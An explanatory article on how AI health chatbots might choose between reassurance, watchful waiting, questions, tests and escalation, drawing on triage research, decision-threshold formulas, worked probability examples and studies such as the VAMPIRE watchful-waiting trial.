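# When AI advisors should recommend gathering evidence rather than reassuring the user

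## The choice an AI advisor faces

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini whether they should worry about a symptom, an official letter or a strange smell in the kitchen. A chatbot that answers is acting as an advisor, and the most important part of its answer is usually what the person should do now. It may advise them not to worry, or to find out more first through a question, a measurement, a test or a few weeks of waiting. Most of the research on this choice comes from medical studies of triage, which means deciding what level of care someone needs and how soon.

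Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are 40, otherwise healthy, and have been tired for three weeks, and asks whether to worry. The message leaves out nearly everything a doctor would want to know next: sex, sleep, mood, medicines, alcohol, weight, and whether anything else changed around the same time.

### Five possible answers

The advisor can do any of these:

- Reassure. Three weeks of tiredness is common and harmless, and the matter ends there. If the tiredness is not harmless, or the advisor had no way to tell, this is false reassurance.
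- Advise waiting, with safety-netting. The person gives it another few weeks, and also learns which changes should make them seek help, how soon and where.
- Ask a question. Has your weight changed? How are you sleeping?
- Recommend a test, such as a blood count.
- Escalate, which means sending the person on to a professional or an emergency service. For this case that might be a routine appointment or, with different facts, a hospital tonight.

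The disposition is the course of action the advice settles on. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a set of test cases for medical chatbots, uses a slightly coarser scheme of four actions: ask for information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, and urgent care. Reassurance and waiting share a label in this scheme, and a blood test would mostly count as non-urgent care, since somebody has to order it. The finer division is worth keeping because waiting, unlike reassurance, leaves the question open.

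The right recommendation can change as the user provides more information. Hua and colleagues give the example of a user who reports only feeling dizzy. The advisor should ask for more detail and briefly address immediate safety. If the user then mentions weakness on one side of the body, the advisor should recommend emergency care. If the user mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery, self-care may be enough. The advice for the tired 40-year-old also depends on further details, since a new baby at home could explain the tiredness, while drenching night sweats would be a reason to investigate.

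### Ways of finding out more

Several of the five actions gather evidence, including asking questions and waiting as well as ordering tests. *Approach to Fatigue in Primary Care* (Elbaroumi, 2026) describes what a general practitioner would do with a tired patient, and most of it happens before any blood is drawn. The doctor asks about sleep, mood, medicines, alcohol and work. Short questionnaires screen for depression, anxiety and sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep). The doctor also asks about red flags, the features that suggest serious disease, including unintended weight loss, persistent fever, night sweats, unexplained bruising and breathlessness on exertion.

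A chatbot can ask nearly all of those questions in seconds, but the answers depend on the user's memory and candour. Home measurements take a little more effort. Someone unsure whether they have lost weight can step on the scales today and again in a fortnight, and someone who feels feverish can take their temperature. A blood test requires an appointment, a needle and a wait for the result, and it can produce an odd value that leads to more tests. Waiting requires nothing on the day, but a disease may get worse in the meantime. If the tiredness lifts, that is good evidence that nothing serious caused it. If it lasts, that is also informative, because Elbaroumi counts fatigue as chronic from six weeks onward, and chronic fatigue calls for a different work-up.

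Doctors disagree about when to stop testing. Elbaroumi's review, a one-author survey of the literature without a systematic search, lists six kinds of first-line blood test for "all patients". It then recommends a conservative approach, often watchful waiting, for patients with no red flags and a low suspicion of serious disease. Either recommendation might apply to the 40-year-old.

### Pretest probability and the two kinds of error

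How much evidence is worth gathering depends partly on the pretest probability, which is the chance that a person has a condition before any test. In *The differential diagnosis of tiredness*, Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues (2016) reviewed 26 studies of patients who saw a primary-care doctor about tiredness. Pooling the more rigorous studies, they estimated that 4.3% of these patients had a serious physical disease, including anaemia (2.8%) and cancer (0.6%). Depression was much more common, at 18.5%.

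White, Zakkak and colleagues (2024), in *Underlying disease risk among patients with fatigue*, found a lower rate of depression in a far larger data set, the records of 304,914 English patients who had reported fatigue for the first time. At age 40, about 4.2% of men and 4.5% of women received a diagnosis of depression within a year. Much of the gap between these figures and 18.5% is probably because White and colleagues left out anyone with an earlier diagnosis of depression. Their figures are therefore the better guide for someone who has never had that diagnosis. An advisor also needs to know the user's sex, because heavy or frequent periods were among the most common new diagnoses in 40-year-old women with fatigue, at 4.5%.

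The two studies also disagree about how strongly tiredness is linked to disease. In the few studies with a comparison group, Stadje and colleagues found physical disease just as often in patients who were not tired, so the tiredness may have been a coincidence. White and colleagues found that more than 100 diseases, including anaemia, were more common after patients reported fatigue. Their study is much larger and deserves more weight, though tired people also get more blood tests, and doctors find more when they look. The English data on cancer are reassuring for this case because the excess risk is mainly in older men, and their risk reaches 7%, compared with 3.4%, only at age 80.

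All of these patients had gone to a doctor. People who ask a chatbot instead may be less ill on average, and White and colleagues suspect the same of people who never report their fatigue. But some people avoid the doctor because they can't afford a visit, however ill they are. The 4% figure is therefore only a rough starting point for an advisor.

Now suppose that 100 people send the same message, that 4 of them have a serious physical disease, and that all 100 take a blood test. The test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 75%, so it flags 3 of the 4. Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is 87.5%, so it clears 84 of the other 96 and wrongly flags 12. Since 3 of the 15 flagged people are ill, a flagged person's chance of having the disease rises from 4% to 20%. The test also clears 1 ill person along with the 84, so a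 cleared person's chance falls to 1 in 85. Neither result proves whether someone has the disease. The same arithmetic applies to a question such as "have you lost weight?", which misses ill people whose weight is steady and flags people who lost weight by dieting.

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more. If the 40-year-old has an iron deficiency that calls for a routine appointment, "get some sleep" is under-triage and "go to the emergency department tonight" is over-triage. Both terms compare the advice with what the available facts called for, not with how the case turned out. If an advisor sends all 100 people to a doctor, 96 will prove to have nothing serious, but that alone doesn't show the advice was wrong.

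Under-triage can delay needed treatment. Over-triage also does harm, though it is mostly visible across many people rather than in any one case. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, and note that clinicians get used to overriding alerts when too many are trivial. It seems plausible that users would learn to ignore a chatbot in the same way, though the cited studies concern hospital alarms.

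### What a doctor has and a chatbot lacks

A doctor facing the same tired patient can look for pallor, feel for swollen lymph nodes or an enlarged thyroid, and listen to the heart. A chatbot cannot examine the patient and has only what the user types or uploads, so it misses any symptom the user leaves out as irrelevant or embarrassing.

This limit is loosening. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, lets users upload medical records and connect data from fitness apps, according to *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* by Advisory Board, a US health-care research firm. Many people were already sharing similar information by hand. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes.

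Even when a user uploads nothing, their older conversations may hold the missing fact. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had another AI model grade each health answer twice, once in isolation and once alongside a profile drawn from that user's earlier chats. About one in four of the conversations that looked safe in isolation looked unsafe when graded with the profile. Advice to fast, for instance, may be safe for a healthy adult but could harm someone with an ulcer or a history of eating disorders. No clinician graded the answers and nobody tracked what happened to the users, so the study measures risk rather than actual injuries.

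A doctor's practice can also book a review in three weeks and notice if the patient doesn't come. A conversation with a chatbot usually ends without any follow-up, so advice to wait has to include all the instructions the user will need, because there may be no later chance to give them. Researchers inside the companies can't see what happens afterwards either. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and could not tell whether any user went on to seek care.

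A chatbot can recommend a blood test but can't order one, so the user decides what happens next. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had used AI for advice on physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. These figures don't show who was right to follow up, but they show that many users treat the chatbot's answer as final, at least for a while.

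Seeing a doctor is also harder for some people than for others. About one in five of KFF's AI health users gave the cost of care as a major reason for turning to AI, and nearly as many said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% said they lacked a provider or could not get an appointment. Users also ask about other people's health. One in seven of the Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child or an ageing parent, so the advisor got its facts second-hand.

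### How many people ask

KFF found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. That total includes people comparing treatments or looking up a diagnosis they already had. The more relevant figure is the 16% of all adults, roughly 40 million people, who had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey in June 2026, reports almost the same figure, 15%, and that a quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

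A second poll by KFF (2026), which interviewed 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. By OpenAI's own count, as reported by Advisory Board, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day.

Conversation logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory as polls do. In the Copilot sample, which is from January 2026 and mostly from outside the United States, nearly one in five health conversations dealt with personal symptoms or conditions. Costa-Gomes and colleagues consider that a minimum, since someone who asks what causes tiredness may well be tired. The largest group of symptom questions, about a third, came from people who, like the 40-year-old, were trying to understand something new or unexpected. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found broadly similar figures in four countries,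 where 5% to 12% of all conversations were about health and 15% to 18% of those were about symptoms. However, their participants were paid crowdworkers, not a representative sample of any population.

Symptom questions made up a larger share of health conversations with Copilot in the evening and at night. At eleven at night, the doctor's office is closed, so the user can go to an emergency department, call a health line if the country has one, or go to bed. An advisor that would recommend a routine blood test at noon must now recommend it for the next day and judge whether that is soon enough.

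### Four views of the choice

One view holds that an advisor should recommend a test only when some possible result would change what the person does next. Defenders of watchful waiting note that most complaints of this kind go away by themselves, and would have the 40-year-old wait for a set time with clear instructions on when to stop waiting. Others favour sending people to care when in doubt, arguing that missing an emergency, which can be fatal, is far worse than losing an afternoon to a needless appointment. A fourth view is that a first message seldom contains enough information to choose any of these, so the advisor should ask questions before it advises.

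## The case for testing only when the result could change the decision

The rule that a test must be able to change the decision comes from medicine, where doctors often order tests that can't. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a teaching chapter from the US National Academies, gives the example of a man whose chest pain comes on with exertion and fits the usual description of angina. He has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease before any test. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so he would get the same treatment without the test.

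The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer expressed this rule mathematically. In 1975 they worked out how likely a disease has to be before treating is better than not treating, if no test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) they added a test to the choice and derived two more probabilities, the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. The doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between the two. If it is lower, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is higher, the doctor should treat without testing.

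### Deriving the thresholds

Take a treatable disease that could explain why the 40-year-old is tired, and let p be its pretest probability. The calculation needs three quantities, all in the same unit, such as days of healthy life or money:

- B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease.
- H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't.
- T is the cost of the test, including any pain, risk, travel and lost time.

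Without a test, treating gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. The gain and the loss balance when pB = (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. The safer and more effective the treatment, the lower the threshold. According to the National Academies chapter, many doctors would give blood thinners for a suspected clot in the lung at a probability of only 5% to 10% if the patient couldn't have the definitive scan. That implies they consider the benefit 9 to 19 times as large as the harm.

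Now add a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp. For someone whom the doctor would otherwise leave untreated, the test helps by finding disease, which is worth p·Se·B on average. It does harm through false alarms, which cost (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H, and it costs T whatever the result. Setting the gain equal to the two costs and solving for p gives:

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp)H + T] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se·B]

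For someone whom the doctor would otherwise treat, the test helps by sparing healthy people a needless treatment, worth (1 − p)·Sp·H. It does harm by missing some of the sick, which costs p(1 − Se)B, and again it costs T. These balance at:

test-treatment threshold = [Sp·H − T] / [Sp·H + (1 − Se)B]

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 95, H is 5, T is 0.5, and the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The treatment threshold is then 5%, the testing threshold about 1.2% and the test-treatment threshold about 28.6%. The table covers the same test at a range of pretest probabilities, with T raised to 2 in the last column.

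| Pretest probability | After a positive result | After a negative result | Best advice if T = 0.5 | Best advice if T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.06% | Neither test nor treat | Neither |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | Neither | Neither |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | Test | Neither |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% | Test | Test |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | Test | Treat without testing |
| 40% | 86% | 6.9% | Treat without testing | Treat without testing |

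If the probability of disease is 0.5% before the test, even a positive result raises it only to 4.3%, which is below the 5% needed for treatment. The test can't change the decision, so it would be a waste even if it were nearly free. The same is true at 40%, because the probability is still 6.9% after a negative result and the doctor should treat anyway.

In the 1% row, a positive result would justify treatment, so the test could change the decision, but it would do so too rarely to be worth its cost. "Test only if the result could change what you do" is therefore a minimum requirement. The expected benefit of changing the decision must also exceed the cost of the test.

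A T of 2 might describe somebody with no insurance or a long journey to the nearest clinic. The testing threshold rises to about 2.9%, so at a pretest probability of 2%, an insured person in a city should have the test and this person should not, even though their symptoms are identical. That may look unfair, but a defender of thresholds would answer that the advice only reflects a burden the person faces whether or not the advisor counts it. The formula also shows that an advisor could help by finding a less burdensome way to get the same answer, such as a free clinic or a home kit.

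### Value of information

The thresholds are a special case of a more general calculation, the value of information. It takes the best action for each possible answer to a question and averages the outcomes, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the expected outcome of the best action available without the answer, and the burden of finding out. If every answer leads to the same action, the first subtraction gives zero and only the burden remains.

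In the example, if 1,000 people each have a pretest probability of 5%, about 50 of them are ill. Without a test, treating everyone gains 50 × 95 units and loses 950 × 5, for a net of zero, the same as treating no one. With the test, the doctor finds and treats 45 of the 50, gaining 4,275 units, and needlessly treats 95 healthy people, losing 475. Subtracting another 500 for the tests themselves leaves 3,300 units, or 3.3 per person.

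This test is worth the most at this pretest probability. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show that a test's value always peaks at the treatment threshold, where the choice between treating and not treating is closest. They trace the method to work by Gould in 1975, with a forerunner in weather forecasting from 1884, when Peirce weighed the profit from correctly predicted tornadoes against the loss from false predictions. Before subtracting its cost, T, the example test is worth at most 3.8 units to anyone, so nobody should take it if T is higher than that.

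The general form matters when an advisor has more than two options. A blood count might lead to an iron supplement, a routine appointment, an urgent referral or nothing at all. The same averaging works for all of them.

### Malaria tests in Burkina Faso

*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) applied the thresholds to rural clinics in Burkina Faso, where nurses see most patients. In its guidelines, the World Health Organization told nurses to give a rapid malaria test to anyone with a fever and to treat those who tested positive. Bisoffi and colleagues used data on 5,220 patients from earlier studies to assess whether the test was worth doing.

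They first measured benefit and harm only in deaths. They assumed that the drugs kill 1 patient in 10,000, and that untreated malaria kills an extra 3.7% of children under five and 0.14% of older patients, whom they call adults. The treatment threshold is then 0.3% for children and 7.1% for adults. The chance that malaria is causing a fever also depends on the season, so they considered four kinds of patient.

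| Patient | Chance that the fever is malaria | Range in which to test, ignoring costs | Advice, ignoring costs | Advice, counting costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, dry season | 3.2% | 0.08% to 3.1% | Treat without testing | Treat without testing |
| Child, rainy season | 63.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% | Treat without testing | Treat without testing |
| Adult, dry season | 1.7% | 1.8% to 89.9% | Neither | Neither |
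| Adult, rainy season | 25.1% | 3% to 60.9% | Test | Neither, or treat with a cheaper drug |

Only one of the four groups should have the test, and only if someone else pays for it. A test cost €0.71, compared with €1 for a child's course of the standard drugs and €2 for an adult's. In the rainy season, the test would have been worth at most €0.44 for a child, even one whose chance of malaria was exactly at the treatment threshold, which is less than it cost. For adults there was also an older drug combination at €0.14 a course, and at that price it makes more sense to treat them without testing.

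In the dry season, the child and the adult both fall just outside the range for testing, the child a tenth of a percentage point above it and the adult a tenth of a point below. Bisoffi and colleagues suspect that their figure for deaths from the drugs is too high. If the true figure were half as large, the adult testing threshold would fall to roughly 0.9%, and with costs ignored, the dry-season adult should be tested. The advice for a child in the rainy season is much more secure because 63% is about 20 times the upper threshold. To count costs, Bisoffi and colleagues also had to put a price on preventing a death, at most €3,150. They call this distasteful but argue that health systems already do it implicitly. The study is a calculation, and nobody has compared clinics that follow it with clinics that follow the guidelines.

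Using a threshold to decide whom to test can lead to more testing as well as less. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used a machine-learning model to estimate each patient's risk of a heart attack, then checked which patients doctors had tested. Doctors tested low-risk patients who didn't benefit and tested too few high-risk patients.

### From treatment to triage

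A chatbot rarely decides on a treatment, but the formulas apply to any action that helps some people and burdens others. Bisoffi and colleagues suggest the broader term "decision threshold" for this reason, and they count referral to a higher level of care among the decisions. For a chatbot, the "treatment" can be a trip to the emergency department, and the "test" can be a question or a home measurement such as temperature.

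Suppose a user reports feeling dizzy. If this is an emergency, reaching hospital tonight is worth 99 units. If it isn't, the trip does 1 unit of harm, counting time, money and a longer queue for everyone else. The advisor should then send the user to hospital if the chance of an emergency is above 1%, which means accepting up to 99 needless trips for each necessary one. Now suppose the advisor can first ask about weakness on one side of the body, a question with 80% sensitivity and specificity that does 0.01 units of harm. By the same formulas, the question is worth asking if the chance of an emergency is between about 0.3% and 3.8%.

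Above that range, the advisor should stop asking questions and send the user to hospital. If the chance of an emergency is 5%, for example, it is still 1.3% after the user reports no weakness, which is above the 1% threshold. The same rule applies to questions as to blood tests, though this is easy to miss because asking seems harmless. In a real emergency, each question delays the ambulance.

A visit to the emergency department also leads to more tests, so its benefit includes whatever the doctors may find and do. That makes B harder to estimate than for a pill. The advisor also needs a reasonable estimate of p, and it is a separate question whether a chatbot's probabilities are good enough for this.

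### Diseases defined by their outcomes

Pauker and Kassirer's formula combines the probability of a disease with the benefit of treating it, and assumes these are independent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that they often aren't. Sometimes the "disease" is the event the treatment is meant to prevent, so the calculation counts the same risk twice.

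Their example is a patient who has taken a blood thinner for some months after a blood clot and must decide whether to continue. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8% and assume a bleed is as bad as a clot. The classic formula divides this harm by both the relative reduction and the 7.1% risk, which gives a treatment threshold of 83%, and no guideline sets a threshold close to that.

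Djulbegovic and colleagues propose taking the diagnosis as certain, since the patient already has a tendency to form clots. The threshold for the risk of another clot is then the harm of treatment divided by its relative risk reduction, which is 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. The trial patients' risk of 7.1% is above that, so on average they should continue treatment.

Both thresholds lead to the same decision for these patients if each is compared with the right number. The patient's chance of having the tendency is 100%, which is above 83%, and the chance of another clot is 7.1%, which is above 5.9%. The error comes from comparing the 7.1% with the 83% and stopping the drug. This objection is therefore a warning about what p refers to, and it doesn't undermine the logic of thresholds. It matters most for questions about prevention, such as whether to keep taking a pill. Someone who asks whether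 a symptom is a sign of disease usually wants to know whether a condition, such as an iron deficiency, is present now.

The same paper also shows how to include the patient's own values. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. For patients who consider a clot 22 times worse than a bleed, it drops to 0.3%. An advisor that uses one threshold for everyone will be wrong for many patients.

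### Results that come in degrees

The formulas treat every result as positive or negative, but a thermometer gives a number, and 40°C means something different from 37.9°C. Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this simplification makes the range for testing too narrow, so doctors who rely on it will test too little. The best cutoff for a positive result depends on the pretest probability. When a disease is unlikely, a doctor should act only on a very abnormal value, which a fixed cutoff doesn't allow.

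Suppose the test in the worked example gives three results: normal, mildly abnormal and strongly abnormal. Of people with the disease, 50% have a mildly abnormal result and 40% a strongly abnormal one. Of people without it, 9.5% have a mildly abnormal result and 0.5% a strongly abnormal one. Combining the two abnormal results gives the original test, with its sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which was useless at a pretest probability of 0.5%. But among 1,000 people with that pretest probability, about 7 would have a strongly abnormal result, and 2 of those 7 (about 29%) would have the disease, far above the 5% needed for treatment.

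Whether it's worth testing 1,000 people to find those 2 depends on the cost of the test, T. At T = 0.5 it isn't, and the testing threshold stays at about 1.2%. At T = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.7% to 0.3%, so the person at 0.5% should be tested. In this example, Mungan's correction makes a difference only when the test is cheap, but many home readings are both cheap and graded. The remedy, which the National Academies chapter already recommended, is to calculate the probability separately for each level of result.

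A test's accuracy can also vary from patient to patient. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) considers someone with a swollen calf. The doctor estimates this patient's own chance of a clot from a clinical score, then updates it with the general sensitivity and specificity of an ultrasound scan. The paper argues that the updated estimate will be wrong except in unusual circumstances. One way this can happen, according to the National Academies chapter, is that a test may be less sensitive early in a disease, when there are few symptoms and the pretest probability is low. A negative result would then be less reassuring than the calculation implies for the people most likely to ask a chatbot whether they should worry. The chapter recommends measuring accuracy separately in different groups of patients. Where nobody has done that, the thresholds are approximate, and a decision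 about a case near one of them could reasonably go either way.

### Several tests, several diseases

Pauker and Kassirer considered one test, but in practice one test often leads to another, which can change whether the first is worth doing. At a pretest probability of 0.5%, the example's blood test isn't worth doing. Suppose there is also a question that is just as accurate and costs only 0.05 units. By itself, the question is useless for the same reason. But suppose the advisor asks it of 10,000 people, of whom 50 are ill, and recommends the blood test only to those who answer yes. 45 of the ill and 995 of the others answer yes. The blood test is then positive for about 40 of those ill people and about 100 of the others, so a person who is positive on both has a 29% chance of being ill. After all costs, the pair is worth about 0.23 units per person.

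Böttcher and Felder compare two general rules for deciding on treatment after several tests. Treating only if every test is positive reduces false alarms and suits unlikely diseases, while treating if any test is positive reduces missed cases and suits likely ones. The order of the tests doesn't affect what the doctor knows at the end, but starting with a cheap test can save money by making an expensive one unnecessary. When the probability of bowel cancer is 2%, a $19 stool test alone is best if treating a sick person does more than 20 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. If the ratio is between about 2.3 and 20, a second stool test should follow a positive first one. Below about 2.3, a colonoscopy should come third, and only 1.7% of people would reach it.

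These results assume that the tests make independent errors. If the question and the blood test both missed the same mild cases, the second test would add less than the calculation suggests. According to the National Academies chapter, researchers seldom check this assumption.

The formulas also consider one disease at a time. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) describes why that's a problem for a brain infection with several possible causes. A negative tuberculosis test may not be enough to stop the tuberculosis drugs, but it does make other infections more likely and may prompt a search for them. Tiredness is even harder, because White and colleagues linked it to more than 100 diseases. An advisor should therefore add up a test's value over everything it might find. If a blood test is worth 0.2 units for each of four unlikely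 diseases and its downsides amount to 0.5 units, no single disease justifies the test, but the total value of 0.8 does. An advisor that checks each disease against its own threshold and finds them all too unlikely would reassure someone who should have been tested.

### How doctors' thresholds differ from calculated ones

When researchers ask doctors for their treatment thresholds, the answers are often far from what the formula gives. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies on tuberculosis of the lungs. The calculated threshold is about 2% to 3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below a 20% to 50% chance of TB. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the average stated threshold was 52.5%. When the researchers asked the same people how likely the good and bad outcomes were and put those estimates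 into the formula, the threshold came out at 2.8%. So the health workers' estimates of the outcomes don't explain why their stated threshold was so high.

One explanation is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they fail to prevent. Including cost and regret in the calculation raised the Rwandan threshold to 11.9%, which closes only part of the gap. Doctors may be leaving too many people with tuberculosis untreated, or the formula may omit something experienced doctors know, such as how quickly a clinic would run out of drugs. The figures can't show which is true. But an AI system that learns from doctors' decisions may pick up very different thresholds from one that calculates them, even if both have the same medical knowledge.

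### Wanting to know

Some people want a test even when the result won't change anything. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients’ and physicians’ perceptions*, an analysis of malpractice claims against general practitioners, describes patients with knee injuries whose doctors refused further tests because the result would not affect treatment. The patients thought that reassurance and ruling out something serious were good enough reasons to test. In *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities*, Rozbroj, Hoo and colleagues (2026) asked 655 adults about abnormalities that would never cause any harm, and 56% said it was valuable to find them, while 20% said it was harmful. Many who valued it doubted that any abnormality is really harmless, so some were probably not judging the harmless abnormalities they were asked about. The participants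 had responded to Facebook advertisements and two thirds had degrees, so they are a poor sample of Australians in general.

Economists have taken this wish seriously for decades. In *Knowing for the Sake of Knowing*, Asch, Patton and Hershey (1990) built a model in which a patient values information by how much it is expected to change the probability of disease. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower*, a 2026 paper on how health systems should price treatments, discusses a similar "value of knowing" that can apply even if a test does not immediately affect treatment. Boyles and colleagues add that a confirmed diagnosis can make patients more willing to finish a long and unpleasant course of drugs, though in that case the result does change what the patient does.

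The threshold approach can include all this by subtracting the value of knowing from T. If the tired 40-year-old values knowing at 0.2 units, the testing threshold falls from about 1.2% to 0.9%. If they value it at more than 0.5 units, the test is worth having at any probability. But an advisor could then justify every test by assuming that the user wants to know.

But the value of knowing depends on the probability, and it can be negative. The example test moves the probability by about 7.6 percentage points on average when it starts at 5%, but by only 0.8 when it starts at 0.5%. At 0.5%, about one in ten people would get a positive result, and 96% of those results would be false alarms. An advisor should tell the user this before recommending anything, because someone who wants the test for peace of mind may then decide differently.

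## The case for waiting and watching first

An advisor can wait before choosing between a test and reassurance. Family doctors often prefer watchful waiting, which means putting off tests and treatment for a set time to see whether the problem goes away. They use it mainly for complaints they can't explain after talking to and examining the patient. Such complaints make up about 13% of consultations, according to *Blood test ordering for unexplained complaints in general practice* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2006).

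Most of these complaints pass without treatment. Van Bokhoven and colleagues estimated that only about 2% of the patients have a serious disease. When disease is that rare, most abnormal results are false alarms, which can lead to more tests, more worry and sometimes a needless procedure. A patient whose complaint persists is more likely to be ill, so the same blood test should be more informative a month later.

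Suppose 1,000 people like the 40-year-old have a blood test now. It flags 30 of the 40 who have a serious physical disease and 120 of the 960 who don't. Now suppose everyone waits three weeks first, and in that time 720 of the 960 recover and 4 of the 40 ill people feel better because their symptoms come and go. Of the 276 people still tired, 13% are ill, up from 4% of the original 1,000. At the same rates, the test then flags 27 ill people and only 30 others.

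With these invented recovery rates, waiting prevents 90 false alarms, but it also misses 3 more ill people and delays the results of 27 others by three weeks. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the disease, because three weeks matter little for a mild iron deficiency and a great deal for acute leukaemia.

### The VAMPIRE trial

The Dutch College of General Practitioners already recommended a four-week wait, but based this advice on theory and consensus. Van Bokhoven and colleagues therefore set up a trial called VAMPIRE (Vague Medical Problems in Research). They randomly assigned general practices to order blood tests at the first visit, to wait four weeks, or to wait with the help of two training sessions and a practice visit.

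The patients were adults with new fatigue, itch, weight change, or abdominal, muscle or joint complaints that their doctor couldn't explain. Doctors excluded anyone whose condition alarmed them. They were supposed to ask everyone else to come back if the complaint lasted more than four weeks.

The researchers planned for 5,000 patients and expected about 100 of them to have a serious disease. The doctors enrolled only 513, far too few to measure how often they would miss a serious disease by waiting.

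*The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2012) reports that doctors mostly followed their instructions. Doctors told to test did so for 92% of patients. Among those told to wait, doctors without the training held back for 86% of patients and doctors with it for 84%, so the training made little difference. Doctors who tested early said they did so because of their own sense of alarm (10 patients), a request from the patient or a relative (7), or something in the history or examination (7).

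Most of the patients (325) had fatigue. Their average age was 41, so they are a good match for the 40-year-old. Among the 296 with usable records, 173 had blood tests at the first visit, including 27 whose doctors should have waited. The laboratories ran four basic tests (haemoglobin, blood sugar, a thyroid hormone test and a marker of inflammation) and 13 more. Within a year, 14 of the 173 (8%) had been diagnosed with a condition that blood tests can detect.

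| Patients who had tests at the first visit | Four basic tests | All 17 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with an abnormal result | 11 | 13 |
| Ill, with normal results | 3 | 1 |
| Not ill, with an abnormal result | 38 | 96 |
| Not ill, with normal results | 121 | 63 |

The 13 extra tests identified two more ill people, both with glandular fever, and produced 58 more false alarms. Roughly this many false alarms should be expected, because laboratories usually set the normal range so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. If the tests err independently, 19% of healthy people will have at least one abnormal result from four tests, and 58% from 17 tests. In the trial the figures were 24% and 60%. An advisor that suggests "a full set of blood tests, just to be safe" will therefore probably cause a false alarm.

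The table makes the tests look somewhat better than they are, because doctors often based the diagnosis on the abnormal result itself. The 14 diagnoses were diabetes (four), anaemia (three), glandular fever (three), and one case each of underactive thyroid, vitamin B12 deficiency, an inherited blood disorder and dust-mite allergy. None was cancer. A month's delay does little harm in most of these conditions, though type 1 diabetes can become dangerous within days.

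Doctors were told to delay blood tests for 138 patients with fatigue, and they did so for 111. Only 24 of those patients came back after four weeks, and 19 had blood tests then. Two of the 19 were ill, one with diabetes and one with haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. The four basic tests missed the haemochromatosis, but the wider set detected it.

At the 8% rate among patients tested immediately, about 9 of the 111 would have had a detectable illness, but the tests at four weeks found 2. Some of the other 7 or so may have had glandular fever and recovered. Others may have had diabetes or anaemia without knowing it. Nobody knows, because the 87 people who stayed away had no blood test at that point. Their staying away doesn't prove that they felt better, either. Van Bokhoven and colleagues point to other studies in which unexplained complaints lasted longer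 than four weeks and many patients stayed away because they had found ways to manage.

The trial also provides little support for the idea that a test is more informative after a wait. The rate of illness among the 19 was 11%, barely above 8%, and one patient more or fewer would change it a lot. VAMPIRE is good evidence that doctors can wait and that most patients then avoid a test, but weak evidence that waiting is safe. Patients who waited were no more anxious or dissatisfied than the others, although the researchers had deliberately not told them that they could have had a blood test immediately.

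### What follows an abnormal result

In *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests* (2019), Watson, Salisbury and colleagues measured the consequences of false alarms in the records of about 137,000 UK patients. All had taken a blood test for inflammation, which doctors often use to rule out serious disease in people with vague symptoms such as tiredness. For every 1,000 patients, there were 236 false alarms, which led to an estimated 710 extra GP appointments, 229 extra blood draw appointments and 24 extra referrals in the next six months. The estimate compares people who had false alarms with healthy people who had normal results. It may be too high, since some of those who had false alarms were probably less well to begin with.

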